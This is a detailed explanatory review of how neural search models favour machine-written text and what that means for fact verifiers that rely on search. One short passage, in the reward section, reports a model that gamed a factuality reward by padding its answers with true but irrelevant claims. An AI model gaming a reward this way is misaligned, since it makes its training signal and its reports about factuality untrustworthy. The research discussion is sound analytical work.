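# Neural retrievers' preference for machine-written text and its effect on search-backed fact verification

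## How a search-backed claim verifier finds and uses evidence

A claim verifier is a system that takes one factual claim, searches for evidence and returns a verdict, such as "supported" or "not supported". Much recent work on verifiers aims to check the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which often produce fluent but false statements. A verifier reads only a few of the passages its search finds, so its verdict depends on how the search ranks them. Since 2023, several studies have reported that neural search models tend to rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a pattern known as source bias. If verifiers' search models share this bias, machine-written pages, along with any errors they contain, could come to fill the evidence.

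### From a chatbot's answer to a search query

PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, wrote in a biography of the baseball pitcher Eric Hacker that he "was named the International League Pitcher of the Year". According to Wikipedia, he was named IL Pitcher of the Week. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) includes this error as an example in its classification of 30 PerplexityAI statements that Wikipedia did not support.

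To catch it automatically, a verifier first has to break the biography into separate claims. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information in the average ChatGPT sentence, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces, so a single verdict on a whole sentence would often hide which pieces were supported. They split the text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. Splitting can lose context, though. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, their method extracted "His notable film credits include The Game", which gives a search engine no way to identify the actor. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also gives the extracting model the neighbouring sentences, so that it can replace pronouns with names, and instructs it to skip opinions, advice and fiction.

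The verifier then forms a search query. The simplest option is to use the claim word for word, as Song and colleagues do. In *FACTS & EVIDENCE*, Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) have a language model add missing context first, since "Headaches are a common side effect of this treatment" doesn't say which treatment. *EAVer* (2026) describes "decompose-search-verify" as the usual approach and departs from it by reusing evidence across related claims. The verifier in *Veri-R1* (2025) writes a plan, then alternates between searching and reasoning before it chooses a label.

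A query that repeats a false claim includes the claim's error. The search about Hacker contains the words "Pitcher of the Year", so a page that makes the same mistake matches those words at least as well as a page that gets the award right.

### First-stage search and reranking

Search over a large collection usually runs in two stages, a fast one that gathers candidates and a slower one that ranks them.

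A lexical retriever scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. The standard example is BM25, which adds up one term for each query word:

score = Σ IDF(w) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·L))

Here f is the number of times the word w occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length divided by the average passage length in the collection, and k₁ and b are adjustable settings. IDF(w) is larger for rarer words. Each repetition of a query word raises the score by less than the one before, and long passages score somewhat lower for the same matches. The score doesn't depend on word order or meaning, so for the query about Hacker, a passage that writes "IL" gets no points for "International" or "League".

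Dense retrievers try to match queries to passages by meaning. One neural network turns the query into a vector (a list of numbers), and another does the same for each passage. The retriever scores each passage by the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying them position by position and adding up the results. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) built both networks from BERT, an early language model, with 768 numbers per vector. They give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a dense retriever can match to a passage about "the villain Sauron". Because passage vectors do not depend on the query, their system could compute the vectors for its 21 million Wikipedia passages in advance.

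For real Google queries, the top 20 passages contained the answer 78.4% of the time with this retriever and 59.1% with BM25. BM25 did better on one of the five test sets, SQuAD, with 68.8% against 63.2%. Annotators wrote the SQuAD questions while looking at the passage, and Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that the shared wording gave BM25 its advantage.

A reranker reads the query and one candidate passage as a single text and estimates how relevant the passage is. If the first search for Hacker's award brings up a passage about computer hackers, a reranker can consider "Hacker" together with "Pitcher" and move that passage down. It can only reorder passages that the first search found. It is also slow, because it can't compute scores before the query arrives. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) therefore describes a pipeline in which BM25 fetches about a thousand passages,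 BERT rescores each of them, and the top ten or fifty go on to the model that answers.

### Reading the evidence set

The top passages in the final ranking form the evidence set. In the last step, as formally defined in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a verifier module, typically a language model, takes a claim and its evidence snippets and outputs SUPPORTED or NOT SUPPORTED. Some systems use finer labels. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) uses four on one of its datasets: supported, refuted, not enough evidence and conflicting evidence.

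Song and colleagues' verifier labels each claim using the titles and snippets of up to ten search results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it and none contradicts any part. It counts as contradicted if a result contradicts any part, and as inconclusive if a part lacks evidence or the results disagree about it. When human annotators applied these labels to 320 claims, they marked 55% as supported and 2.8% as contradicted. The rest were inconclusive, 40% because a part lacked evidence and 2.2% because the results conflicted. Because contradictions were so rare, the final metric merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class.

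The figures suggest that a false claim which fails this test will usually fail because the evidence doesn't address it, though they don't show how many of the unsupported claims were false. In such cases, a single page that repeats the error would supply the missing evidence. The Hacker claim fits this pattern. Min and colleagues class the weekly award as a contradiction, but a pitcher could win both awards, so a lenient verifier might see no conflict. The claim would then fail only because no page in the evidence set mentions a yearly award. If a page did mention one, the verdict could become a false support, meaning a verdict of "supported" on a false claim.

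It is harder to say how much the ranking matters. In the same annotation study, the first search result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, results six to nine between 27% and 29%, and the last only 13.3%, so the rate declined gently until the last result. Boonsanong and colleagues examined 30 wrong predictions by their tool and attributed 53.3% to evidence retrieval, 26.7% to faulty claims and 20% to faulty judgement. That is a small sample, and the retrieval failures often came from missing pages or blocked downloads, which reordering would not fix. They also tested the choice of ranker more directly, by changing only the model that picks passages out of the downloaded pages. The tool's F1 score for detecting errors in ChatGPT's text (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.46 with BM25 and 0.84 with a recent dense model.

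### How rankers learn what counts as relevant

BM25 has only its few settings to tune. Dense retrievers and rerankers learn from examples, in a procedure called relevance supervision: the training data pair each query with a passage labelled relevant, the positive, and set it against passages treated as not relevant, the negatives. Training of this kind is contrastive. With s⁺ for the score of the positive and s⁻ for the score of a negative, Karpukhin and colleagues minimise

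loss = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ]

If the positive scores 2 and a single negative scores 1, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Raising the positive's score to 3 lowers the loss to 0.13. Over many thousands of such adjustments, the networks learn to score positives high and negatives low. The loss has no term for truth, and the networks can lower it by using any feature of the text that separates positives from negatives.

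Training therefore depends heavily on the choice of negatives. Random passages are easy to tell apart from the positive. BM25 supplies harder negatives, which share many words with the question but lack the answer. For each question, the best version of the 2020 retriever used one BM25 negative and the positives of the other questions in the same batch of 128. Rerankers can learn the same way. *Rank-DistiLLM* (2024) describes a common recipe that contrasts one relevant passage with seven others drawn from a strong retriever's top 200 results.

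The training examples very often come from *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016), a Microsoft dataset of about 1.01 million questions that people typed into Bing and 8.8 million passages from web pages. For each question, human editors read about ten passages that Bing had retrieved, wrote an answer from them and marked the ones they had used. These marks became the relevance labels. Bajaj and colleagues warn that the labels are incomplete because the editors did not have to mark every useful passage, so a passage that answers the question may well enter training as a negative. The dataset is still in use a decade later. For example, the search system for physics papers in *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) relies on a small reranker trained on it.

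### Scoring a ranking: NDCG

Researchers commonly grade rankers with NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first k results). The metric divides each relevant result's gain by log₂(position + 1), so a relevant passage counts for its full gain in first place, 63% of it in second and 50% in third. It then divides the sum by the sum for the best possible order, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

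If two of three results are relevant and they rank first and third, the sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best order would put them first and second, for a sum of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so NDCG@3 is 1.5 / 1.63, or 0.92. If the irrelevant passage ranks first instead, the score drops to 1.13 / 1.63, or 0.69. Like the training loss, NDCG takes the relevance labels as given, so a passage on Hacker's career that names the wrong award receives full gain if it is labeled "relevant".

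### What the verdicts are for

Claim verifiers can be used to grade language models. A model's FActScore is the share of atomic facts in each answer that a chosen knowledge source supports, averaged over its answers. When people checked biographies against Wikipedia, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Min and colleagues then automated the procedure and graded 6,500 more biographies, which would have cost about $26,000 by hand. PerplexityAI's biographies contained about 41 facts on average, so wrongly marking one fact as supported raises the score of a typical biography by about 2.5 percentage points.

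The definition assumes that the knowledge source does not conflict with itself, and Min and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because it comes reasonably close. Verifiers that search the open web cannot rely on this assumption. Bajaj and colleagues observed in 2016 that texts from different web documents may often conflict.

The other use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and the model shifts towards answers that score well. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, compute the reward from T, the number of claims in an answer, and F, the number that a verifier finds supported:

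reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first term represents precision, the second detail and the third relevance, with λ and μ as weights. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, one of them false. If the verifier rejects the false claim, the first term is 9/11, or 0.82. If it wrongly marks the claim as supported, the first term rises to 10/11, or 0.91, and the detail term rises too, so training pushes the model towards repeating the falsehood. The team cut verification time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, which made such training practical, and reports that hallucination rates fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks. It measured that fall with the original, slower version of the verifier, so the result would not reveal errors that both versions make.

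Models do learn to exploit flaws in a reward. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model in that project wrote one sentence about him, followed by a long list of correct facts about immigration law. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward of this kind and found that it rose with the number of such true but irrelevant claims.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a blunter rule, under which an answer earns 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise. The passages don't have to support the answer, so a false claim goes unpenalized whenever the passage that would contradict it isn't retrieved, whether or not any other page repeats the error. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two baselines, this reward and one based on VeriScore.

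### The argument from ranking to false support

Source bias concerns two passages that say the same thing, and exchanging one for the other should leave a verdict as it was. To get from the preference to worse verdicts takes further steps. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Of two passages that say the same thing, rankers put the machine-written one higher.
2. The rankers that real verifiers use do so too.
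3. Enough of the searched text is machine-written for this preference to change the evidence set.
4. The pages that it lets in repeat the error under test more often than the pages they displace.
5. The verifier accepts what those pages state as support for the claim.

If all five hold, false support becomes more common.

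## What source bias is and how it is measured

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term source bias and an experiment that later studies have reused and extended. The experiment tests the first premise of the argument, that neural retrievers prefer machine-written text.

A ranker's preference for machine-written text counts as source bias only if the human-written and machine-written passages have the same meaning and are equally relevant to the query. Otherwise, machine-written pages might rank high for other reasons. They might answer the query better, in which case the ranking would be correct. They might also be shorter. Earlier research reviewed in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that neural retrievers tend to score short passages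 highly, sometimes above passages that contain the answer. Or the pages might repeat the words that people type into search engines, which would raise their BM25 scores no matter who wrote them.

A language model may also favour its own output when it grades answers or reads evidence. That preference would take effect after the search, once the passages are already in the evidence set. Most of the rankers in the experiments below are small models of roughly 100 million parameters, which score text and did not generate any of the passages they ranked.

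### Two versions of every document

To hold meaning and relevance fixed, Dai and colleagues made a machine-written version of every document in two existing datasets. SciFact has 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and 300 test claims to check against them. NQ320K has 109,739 Wikipedia passages and 7,830 test questions. The prompt was just "Please rewrite the following text", followed by the document. Llama 2 rewrote both collections, and ChatGPT rewrote only SciFact because of the cost.

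The machine-written versions mostly make small changes to the originals. In an encyclopedia entry on alleles, "also called allelomorph" became "also known as an allelomorph", and "a given site (locus)" became "a specific location (locus)". About 80% of the vocabulary in a typical SciFact abstract reappears in the Llama 2 version, compared with closer to 60% for NQ320K.

The language models produced the rewrites without access to the queries, so they could not tailor their wording to the search terms. Dai and colleagues gave each rewrite the same relevance label as its original because it is meant to convey the same content. They then put both versions into one collection, where a retriever ranks relevant originals against their rewrites.

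They also searched the two versions separately. The dense retriever ANCE had an NDCG@1 of 38.7 when searching only the SciFact originals and 41.0 when searching only Llama 2's rewrites (these studies multiply NDCG by 100). On NQ320K its scores were 50.6 and 49.3, and no ranker's scores for the two versions differed by more than four points on either dataset. The rewrites had evidently kept what a ranker needs to match them to queries. A ranker can have similar scores on the separate collections and still be biased. If it added a fixed bonus to every machine-written passage, the order within an all-machine collection would stay the same, and the bonus would affect the ranking only when the two versions were searched together.

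### Relative Δ

In the mixed collection, Dai and colleagues compute NDCG twice from the same ranking. For the human score, they treat all machine-written documents as irrelevant but leave them in place. For the machine score, they treat the human-written documents that way instead. Suppose a query has one relevant original, and the ranker places its machine-written version first and the original third. At k = 1, the machine score is 1 and the human score is 0. At k = 3, the machine score is still 1, but the human score rises to 0.5 because NDCG halves the credit for a document in third place.

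Relative Δ is the gap between the two scores, averaged over all queries, divided by their mean:

Relative Δ = (NDCG_human − NDCG_machine) / [½ (NDCG_human + NDCG_machine)] × 100%

A negative Relative Δ means the ranker favours machine-written text. For ANCE on SciFact with Llama 2's rewrites, NDCG@1 was 15.3 for the originals and 24.7 for the rewrites. Dividing the gap of −9.4 by the mean of 20.0 gives a Relative Δ of −47.0%.

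SciFact labels each abstract as relevant or not, so NDCG@1 is the share of claims for which the first result is relevant. Out of 300 claims, ANCE ranked a relevant original first for 46, a relevant machine-written version first for 74, and an irrelevant abstract first for 180. Its Relative Δ of −47% therefore means that when ANCE ranked a relevant abstract first, it was the machine-written version 62% of the time. An unbiased ranker would choose that version about 50% of the time, giving a Relative Δ near 0, and a ranker that always chose it would score −200%.

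Dividing by the mean also makes small gaps look large when a ranker does badly overall. On NQ320K, TF-IDF, an older lexical method related to BM25, had an NDCG@1 of 7.1 for human-written text and 3.4 for machine-written text. The difference is only 3.7 points, compared with 9.4 for ANCE, but it gives a Relative Δ of +70.5%.

### Results of the first experiments

Dai and colleagues tested two lexical retrievers, four dense retrievers and two rerankers. The rerankers, MiniLM and monoT5, were tested only on SciFact, where they reordered the top 100 results from BM25. The table gives Relative Δ in percent, first at k = 1, then at k = 5.

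| Ranker | Type | SciFact, Llama 2 | SciFact, ChatGPT | NQ320K, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | lexical | 25.6 / 6.5 | 30.5 / 6.3 | 70.5 / 26.7 |
| BM25 | lexical | 23.9 / 6.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 16.5 / 8.1 |
| ANCE | dense | −47.0 / −14.2 | −31.4 / −10.1 | −26.9 / −9.4 |
| BERM | dense | −37.0 / −13.5 | −32.8 / −8.9 | −51.8 / −20.5 |
| TAS-B | dense | −45.3 / −9.7 | −22.1 / −5.0 | −7.1 / −2.4 |
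| Contriever | dense | −25.5 / −5.5 | −31.6 / −7.0 | −22.6 / −6.5 |
| MiniLM | reranker | −42.2 / −6.8 | −64.4 / −15.0 | not tested |
| monoT5 | reranker | −67.3 / −11.0 | −59.4 / −13.7 | not tested |

All four dense retrievers favoured the rewrites in every setting. TF-IDF favoured the originals. BM25 did too, except with ChatGPT's rewrites, where it showed no preference at k = 1 or k = 5 and slightly favoured the rewrites at k = 3. Dai and colleagues suggest that lexical retrievers favour human text because people also wrote the queries and chose similar words.

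The reranker results suggest that a lexical first stage gives little protection against source bias in the two-stage searches that verifiers often use. On SciFact with Llama 2's rewrites, BM25 put a relevant original first for 26.7% of claims and a relevant rewrite first for 21.0%. After monoT5 reordered the same candidates, the figures were 19.7% and 39.7%. MonoT5 put a relevant abstract first for more claims overall, but the whole increase came from the machine-written versions.

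The gaps are much smaller at k = 5, where ANCE's shrinks from −47.0% to −14.2%. An original ranked second, just below its rewrite, gets no gain at k = 1 but 63% of the full gain at k = 5. Even a ranker that always put the rewrite first and the original second would score only −45% at k = 5. The k = 5 figures are the better guide for a verifier that reads five or ten passages, because they reflect searches in which the original is often retrieved too, a little below the rewrite.

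The choice of prompt also affects the result. When Llama 2 rewrote SciFact using nine other common prompts, such as "Paraphrase the provided text while maintaining its meaning", relative Δ was negative in 35 of the 36 combinations of prompt and dense retriever and zero in the other. But for ANCE alone, it ranged from −1.4% to −50.7%. Several of these prompts asked for a summary or a shorter version, so the twins probably differed in content as well as wording.

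Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reran ANCE, TAS-B and Contriever on the published Llama 2 rewrites and obtained the same scores at every cut-off they report. This confirms the calculations, but since the texts were the same it says little about how widely the result holds. (Their paper prints the formula for Relative Δ without the ½, which would halve every value. Their figures follow the version given above.)

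### Cocktail: sixteen datasets

*Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to 16 datasets, including financial and medical questions, arguments, scientific citations and three collections made for fact checking. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 rewrote all of the documents, again without being given the queries. The benchmark covers BM25, eight neural retrievers and two rerankers.

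Averaged over all datasets, Relative Δ at k = 1 was between −25.1% and −36.0% for each of the ten neural rankers, and +22.0% for BM25. It was negative in 142 of the 160 combinations of neural ranker and dataset. The main exception was HotpotQA, whose questions require information from two Wikipedia passages, where the neural average was +1.9%. On the fact-checking collections, which most closely match what claim verifiers do, the neural averages were −16.7% for FEVER, −30.4% for Climate-FEVER and −28.5% for SciFact.

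Llama 2 may have been trained on questions from 15 of the 16 datasets, so those questions could have influenced its rewrites even though the queries were withheld. The other dataset, NQ-UTD, is new and avoids this problem with 80 questions about events between November 2023 and January 2024. The neural rankers favoured the machine-written versions on this dataset too, by 39.3% on average.

Individual figures are less stable than the averages. ANCE's score on SciFact was −47.0% in the first experiments and −29.6% in Cocktail, while Contriever's went from −25.5% to +1.5%. Both studies used SciFact's 300 claims and rewrites by Llama 2, so these shifts presumably come from details such as the version of each ranker. A few claims can cause shifts this large. With 120 relevant first results, ANCE would move from −47% to about −30% if five claims switched from the rewrite to the original. A rough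 95% confidence interval around the original −47%, based on the split of 74 rewrites to 46 originals, runs from about −12% to −82%. The evidence for source bias comes from the many negative results across rankers and datasets, and a single ranker's figure on SciFact is weak evidence.

Dai and colleagues also report that rankers with better NDCG tended to be more biased, with a correlation of −0.772 between average NDCG@1 and average Relative Δ. The averages they print for the ten neural rankers give a weaker correlation of about −0.62. With so few models, it is hard to tell from either figure whether better rankers are generally more biased.

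### ΔNDSR@5: who fills the top five

Relative Δ looks only at relevant documents. A verifier reads whatever the search returns, including passages that turn out not to help. Huang and colleagues use a measure that counts everything in the first five places. The positions have the same weights as in NDCG: 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, for a total of 2.95. The human share is the combined weight of the positions that human-written passages hold, divided by 2.95. The machine share works the same way, and

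ΔNDSR@5 = human share − machine share

The result lies between −1 and 1, and negative values again mean that machine-written text ranks higher overall. If machine-written passages rank first and third and human-written ones take the other three places, the machine share is 1.5 / 2.95, or 0.51, and the human share is 0.49. ΔNDSR@5 is then about −0.02, even though three of the five passages are human-written.

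Huang and colleagues applied the measure to 13 neural retrievers on 14 of the Cocktail datasets. Five of the retrievers were trained in the usual way on relevance labels, and their scores were negative in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset. Their average was about −0.10, so machine-written text made up half of the documents but about 55% of the weighted top five. The strongest result was −0.340, for the retriever coCondenser on a collection of COVID-19 research, where machine-written text held 67% of the weighted top five. The other eight retrievers, which were general-purpose embedding models and retrievers trained without relevance labels, showed mixed preferences.

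For ANCE on SciFact, ΔNDSR@5 was −0.025, a split of roughly 51 to 49 that was not statistically significant. This is a much smaller bias than a Relative Δ of −47% suggests. The difference arises partly because ΔNDSR@5 covers the top five results instead of only the first, and partly because it counts irrelevant passages. The collection also contributes because, unlike the open web, it pairs every machine-written passage with a human-written one that has a similar score, and the two largely cancel out if both reach the top five.

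### Are the twins equal?

The design depends on the rewrites and the originals being equally relevant. Dai and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model to compare the two versions and found similarities mostly above 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. But an embedding model works much like a dense retriever, so it could miss the same differences or have the same bias.

The researchers therefore also had people compare the texts. The annotators were the researchers and highly educated colleagues. For each dataset, they read 50 randomly chosen sets of a query, a human-written original and its machine rewrite, without knowing which version was which. They judged which version was more relevant to the query or whether the two were equal. At least three people judged each set, and the majority decided. The majority rated the two versions equally relevant in all 50 SciFact sets and in 98% of the NQ320K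 sets, and favoured the original in the other 2%. In a second round, annotators compared fluency, coherence and density of information. The majority rated the versions equal in 86% of the SciFact pairs and 90% of the NQ320K pairs, and the rest were split almost evenly between human and machine.

This is reasonable evidence that the rewrites are not plainly better texts, which makes it hard to attribute the rankers' preference to the rewrites' merits. But the check was small, and people with a stake in the outcome helped carry it out. Fifty ties out of fifty are compatible with a real difference in up to about 6% of pairs. Annotators also agreed less about quality, with all three choosing "equal" in fewer than half of the SciFact pairs judged equal. A ranker may also respond to differences too small for a person to call one version more relevant, and these can decide the ranking when two scores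 are close.

The annotators did not have to check the facts. A rewrite that changed a dosage or reversed a finding could still be just as relevant to the query, and might read just as well. Their check supports treating the original and the rewrite as equally relevant, and so supports the measurement of source bias. For fact verification, two passages are interchangeable only if they also agree on the point the claim is about.

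### Does length explain the preference?

Llama 2 tends to shorten the text it rewrites. Its versions of the NQ320K passages averaged 174 words, against 200 for the originals, and the rewrites were shorter in 15 of Cocktail's 16 datasets. Since neural retrievers often rank shorter text higher, some of the apparent source bias could be a preference for brevity.

The first experiments gave weak evidence that shorter length was not the full explanation. ChatGPT's rewrites of SciFact were slightly longer than the originals on average, at 203.6 words against 201.8, yet all four dense retrievers favoured them. Many individual rewrites may still have been shorter than their originals.

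Huang and colleagues tested length more directly. They had another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrite every passage to be slightly longer while keeping its meaning. The new versions were on average 3% to 45% longer than the human originals, depending on the dataset. If retrievers preferred machine-written text only because it was shorter, they should have preferred the human originals in this test.

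For the five retrievers with relevance supervision, ΔNDSR@5 remained negative in 64 of the 70 combinations, significantly so in 34, and became significantly positive in five. Four of those five were on HotpotQA, where the new versions were more than a third longer than the originals. The average ΔNDSR@5 shrank by more than half, from about −0.10 to −0.05.

Huang and colleagues conclude that length affects the size of the preference but doesn't explain its direction. That seems right, but the longer versions came from a different language model, Qwen, so its style may have contributed to the drop along with the extra words. The test also overcorrects for length by replacing an advantage with a disadvantage. With passages of equal length, the preference would probably fall between the two averages.

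Length seems to matter less for fact checking. Across FEVER, Climate-FEVER and SciFact, the average for the same five retrievers moved only from −0.086 to −0.074, and all 15 retriever-dataset combinations stayed negative.

### Do rewrites from 2023 represent today's pages?

Much of the machine-written text that a verifier may come across probably comes from models newer than Llama 2 and the ChatGPT of 2023. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues repeated the measurement with rewrites by Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, using the same five retrievers and five of the Cocktail datasets. The retrievers again favoured the machine-written version in all 25 combinations. The average ΔNDSR@5 was −0.09, compared with −0.12 for Llama 2's rewrites on the same datasets.

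The retrievers therefore still preferred machine-written text when it came from a newer and larger model by another developer, but the preference was about a quarter weaker. It was weaker still on Natural Questions, the dataset behind NQ320K, where the five retrievers scored between −0.013 and −0.034 with Qwen's text, compared with −0.042 to −0.099 with Llama 2's. It is unclear from one comparison whether the preference is fading as language models improve or Qwen simply rewrites differently. None of the five datasets was a fact-checking collection, so the published figures for FEVER and SciFact are still based on text from Llama 2 and ChatGPT and on the versions lengthened by Qwen2.5.

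Even with a different model, the experiments also differ from the web because all of their machine-written passages paraphrase something a person wrote. A model that writes a page from a short prompt chooses the content as well as the wording, and it may tailor the page to a likely search query. Such a page could rank higher than a paraphrase because it matches the query more closely, or lower because it leaves out detail that the searcher wants. The paired design excludes both effects to isolate the influence of wording on ranking, so the total advantage or disadvantage of machine-written pages in a real search could be quite different.

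## Whether predictable wording explains the preference

The earliest explanations of source bias concern the wording of the rewrites. Language models write by choosing likely words, and most neural retrievers start out as small language models such as BERT. If a retriever keeps some of BERT's ability to predict words, it might give higher scores to predictable text, whoever wrote it. Machine-written passages would then rank higher because their wording is more predictable.

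### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a particular language model. The model assigns a probability to each word in the text (strictly, to each token, which may be only part of a word). For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ )

If a model gives three words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had to choose among four equally likely words each time. Replacing the last word with a more common synonym with probability 1/2 lowers the perplexity to about 2.5 without changing the meaning.

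Perplexity depends on the model used to measure it. Llama 3 predicts each word from the words before it, while BERT hides one word at a time and predicts it from the words on both sides. Some studies report the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 1.39 instead of 4 in the example.

### Concentrated meaning and lower perplexity

Dai and colleagues suggested that language models work somewhat like compressors, keeping essential information and dropping incidental detail. To test this, they used an OpenAI embedding model to turn the SciFact abstracts and their machine-written rewrites into vectors, then computed the singular values of each collection. Singular values measure the strength of a collection's independent directions, and Dai and colleagues interpret the strong directions as main topics and the weak ones as noise. The rewrites had larger values in the strong directions and smaller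 values in the weak ones. The researchers take this to mean that the rewrites are more focused and easier to match to a query.

This evidence is weak because the differences are only around 1% and describe whole collections, not individual abstracts. If Llama 2 gave all its rewrites a similar style, the strongest values could rise without any abstract becoming more focused. The analysis also doesn't use any retriever's scores, so it can't show that concentrated meaning affects ranking.

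Dai and colleagues also found that the SciFact rewrites by Llama 2 and ChatGPT had lower perplexity under BERT than the originals. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity with two newer models, Llama 3 and Qwen3-8B, and found that Llama 2's rewrites had lower average perplexity in all 12 text collections. Under Qwen3-8B, the average fell from 7.8 to 6.7 on SciFact, from 13.5 to 10.0 on FEVER and from 31.1 to 17.8 on a collection of financial questions and answers. The rewrites are clearly more predictable, but further evidence is needed to show that this is why retrievers prefer them.

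### Changing only the sampling temperature

In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) set out to show that low perplexity causes the higher scores. They first varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often a language model picks a less likely word. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely word.

Llama 2 rewrote documents from DL19 (web searches over MS MARCO passages), TREC-COVID (COVID-19 research), and SCIDOCS (scientific papers) at six temperatures between 0 and 1. Human annotators compared 20 rewrites per dataset and temperature with their originals, without knowing which was which. The majority judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in 356 of the 360 comparisons and preferred the rewrite in the other four.

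At higher temperatures, the rewrites had higher average perplexity under BERT and received lower average scores from ANCE. The correlation between the two averages was below −0.8 in all three datasets. TAS-B and Contriever showed similar patterns.

Llama 2 wrote all of the texts in this experiment, so the pattern can't come from a difference between human and machine authors. But there were only six temperatures, so each correlation is calculated from about six averages, and a correlation of that kind doesn't show how large the effect is. Temperature may also change other features of the text, such as how rare its words are or how closely it follows the original.

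The experiment also covers only a small part of the perplexity gap between human and machine text. On Wang and colleagues' scale, the DL19 rewrites had a perplexity 0.44 below the originals at a temperature of 0 and 0.43 below at 0.6. On the other two datasets, the gap started at 0.41 and shrank to 0.39 on one and 0.38 on the other. Raising the temperature to 0.6 therefore closed between 2% and 7% of the gap. The pattern would have to continue across the rest of the gap to explain source bias.

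### The causal graph and the regression

Wang and colleagues then estimated the effect of perplexity from the difference between the originals and the rewrites. They started with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second:

- The meanings of the query and the document determine how relevant the document really is, and this influences the retriever's score.
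- The document's meaning also influences its perplexity, since a casual conversation is easier to predict than a research paper.
- The document's source, human or machine, influences perplexity, because language models favour likely words when they write and lose some rare patterns during training.
- Perplexity influences the score.

According to this graph, simply comparing perplexity with scores could mislead, because a document's meaning affects both. Wang and colleagues therefore use source as an instrument, meaning something that changes the suspected cause but has no other route to the outcome. They fit two regressions:

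perplexity = β₁ × source + remainder

score = β₂ × (perplexity predicted from source) + remainder

Source is 1 for a rewrite and 0 for an original. A negative β₂ means that lower perplexity is associated with higher scores and, if the graph is right, that lower perplexity causes them. The table gives β₂ for six retrievers, with † marking estimates that differ significantly from zero (p < 0.05). Values can't be compared across columns because each retriever scores on its own scale.

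| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | ANCE | TAS-B | Contriever | coCondenser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL19 | −9.32† | −28.15† | −0.52† | −0.96† | −0.02 | −0.69† |
| TREC-COVID | −1.69† | +2.42 | +0.09 | −0.48† | −0.05† | −0.32† |
| SCIDOCS | −2.44 | −6.42† | −0.23 | −0.39 | −0.02 | −0.26 |

Of the 18 estimates, 16 are negative and 10 are significantly so. That is far more than chance would produce, but the result varies by dataset. Five of the six retrievers have a significant estimate on DL19, four on TREC-COVID, and only one, RoBERTa, on SCIDOCS.

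The two positive estimates are not significant, but they are hard to reconcile with the other evidence. On TREC-COVID, ANCE and RoBERTa strongly favoured the rewrites, with a Relative Δ of −33.6% and −48.1% at k = 3. ANCE's estimate also has the opposite sign to its temperature result on the same dataset. One possible reason is that TREC-COVID has hundreds of relevant documents per query. The regression averages over all of them, while Relative Δ at k = 3 depends on the few ranked in the top three. Whatever the reason, a positive β₂ can't explain a preference for text with lower perplexity.

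### Why the instrument is open to doubt

Because source has only two values, the two regressions reduce to one division:

β₂ = (average score of rewrites − average score of originals) / (average perplexity of rewrites − average perplexity of originals)

The rewrites always had lower perplexity on average, so the denominator of β₂ is always negative, and β₂ is negative whenever the rewrites score higher on average, whatever the reason. The estimate measures the effect of perplexity only if a text's source affects its score only through perplexity. Wang and colleagues state this assumption in an appendix, but the regression can't test it.

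Passage length shows the problem. For ANCE on DL19 at a temperature of 0, β₂ was −0.44 and the rewrites' perplexity was 0.44 lower, so their average score must have been about 0.19 higher. Llama 2 also shortened the passages in this collection by an average of three words, from 58 to 55. If length replaced perplexity in the formula, each extra word would appear to lower the score by about 0.06, with roughly the same statistical significance. The data fit both conclusions, and a mixture of the two, equally well.

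Length is a realistic alternative explanation, since the preference weakened when Huang and colleagues lengthened the rewrites. They also found that Llama 2's rewrites use slightly rarer words than the originals, as measured by IDF. Small changes in meaning are another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues chose the instrument partly because such changes could distort a direct comparison, but rewriting causes them, so they vary with the instrument and can distort its estimate too. The annotators' check makes large differences in relevance unlikely, but it could easily miss small ones.

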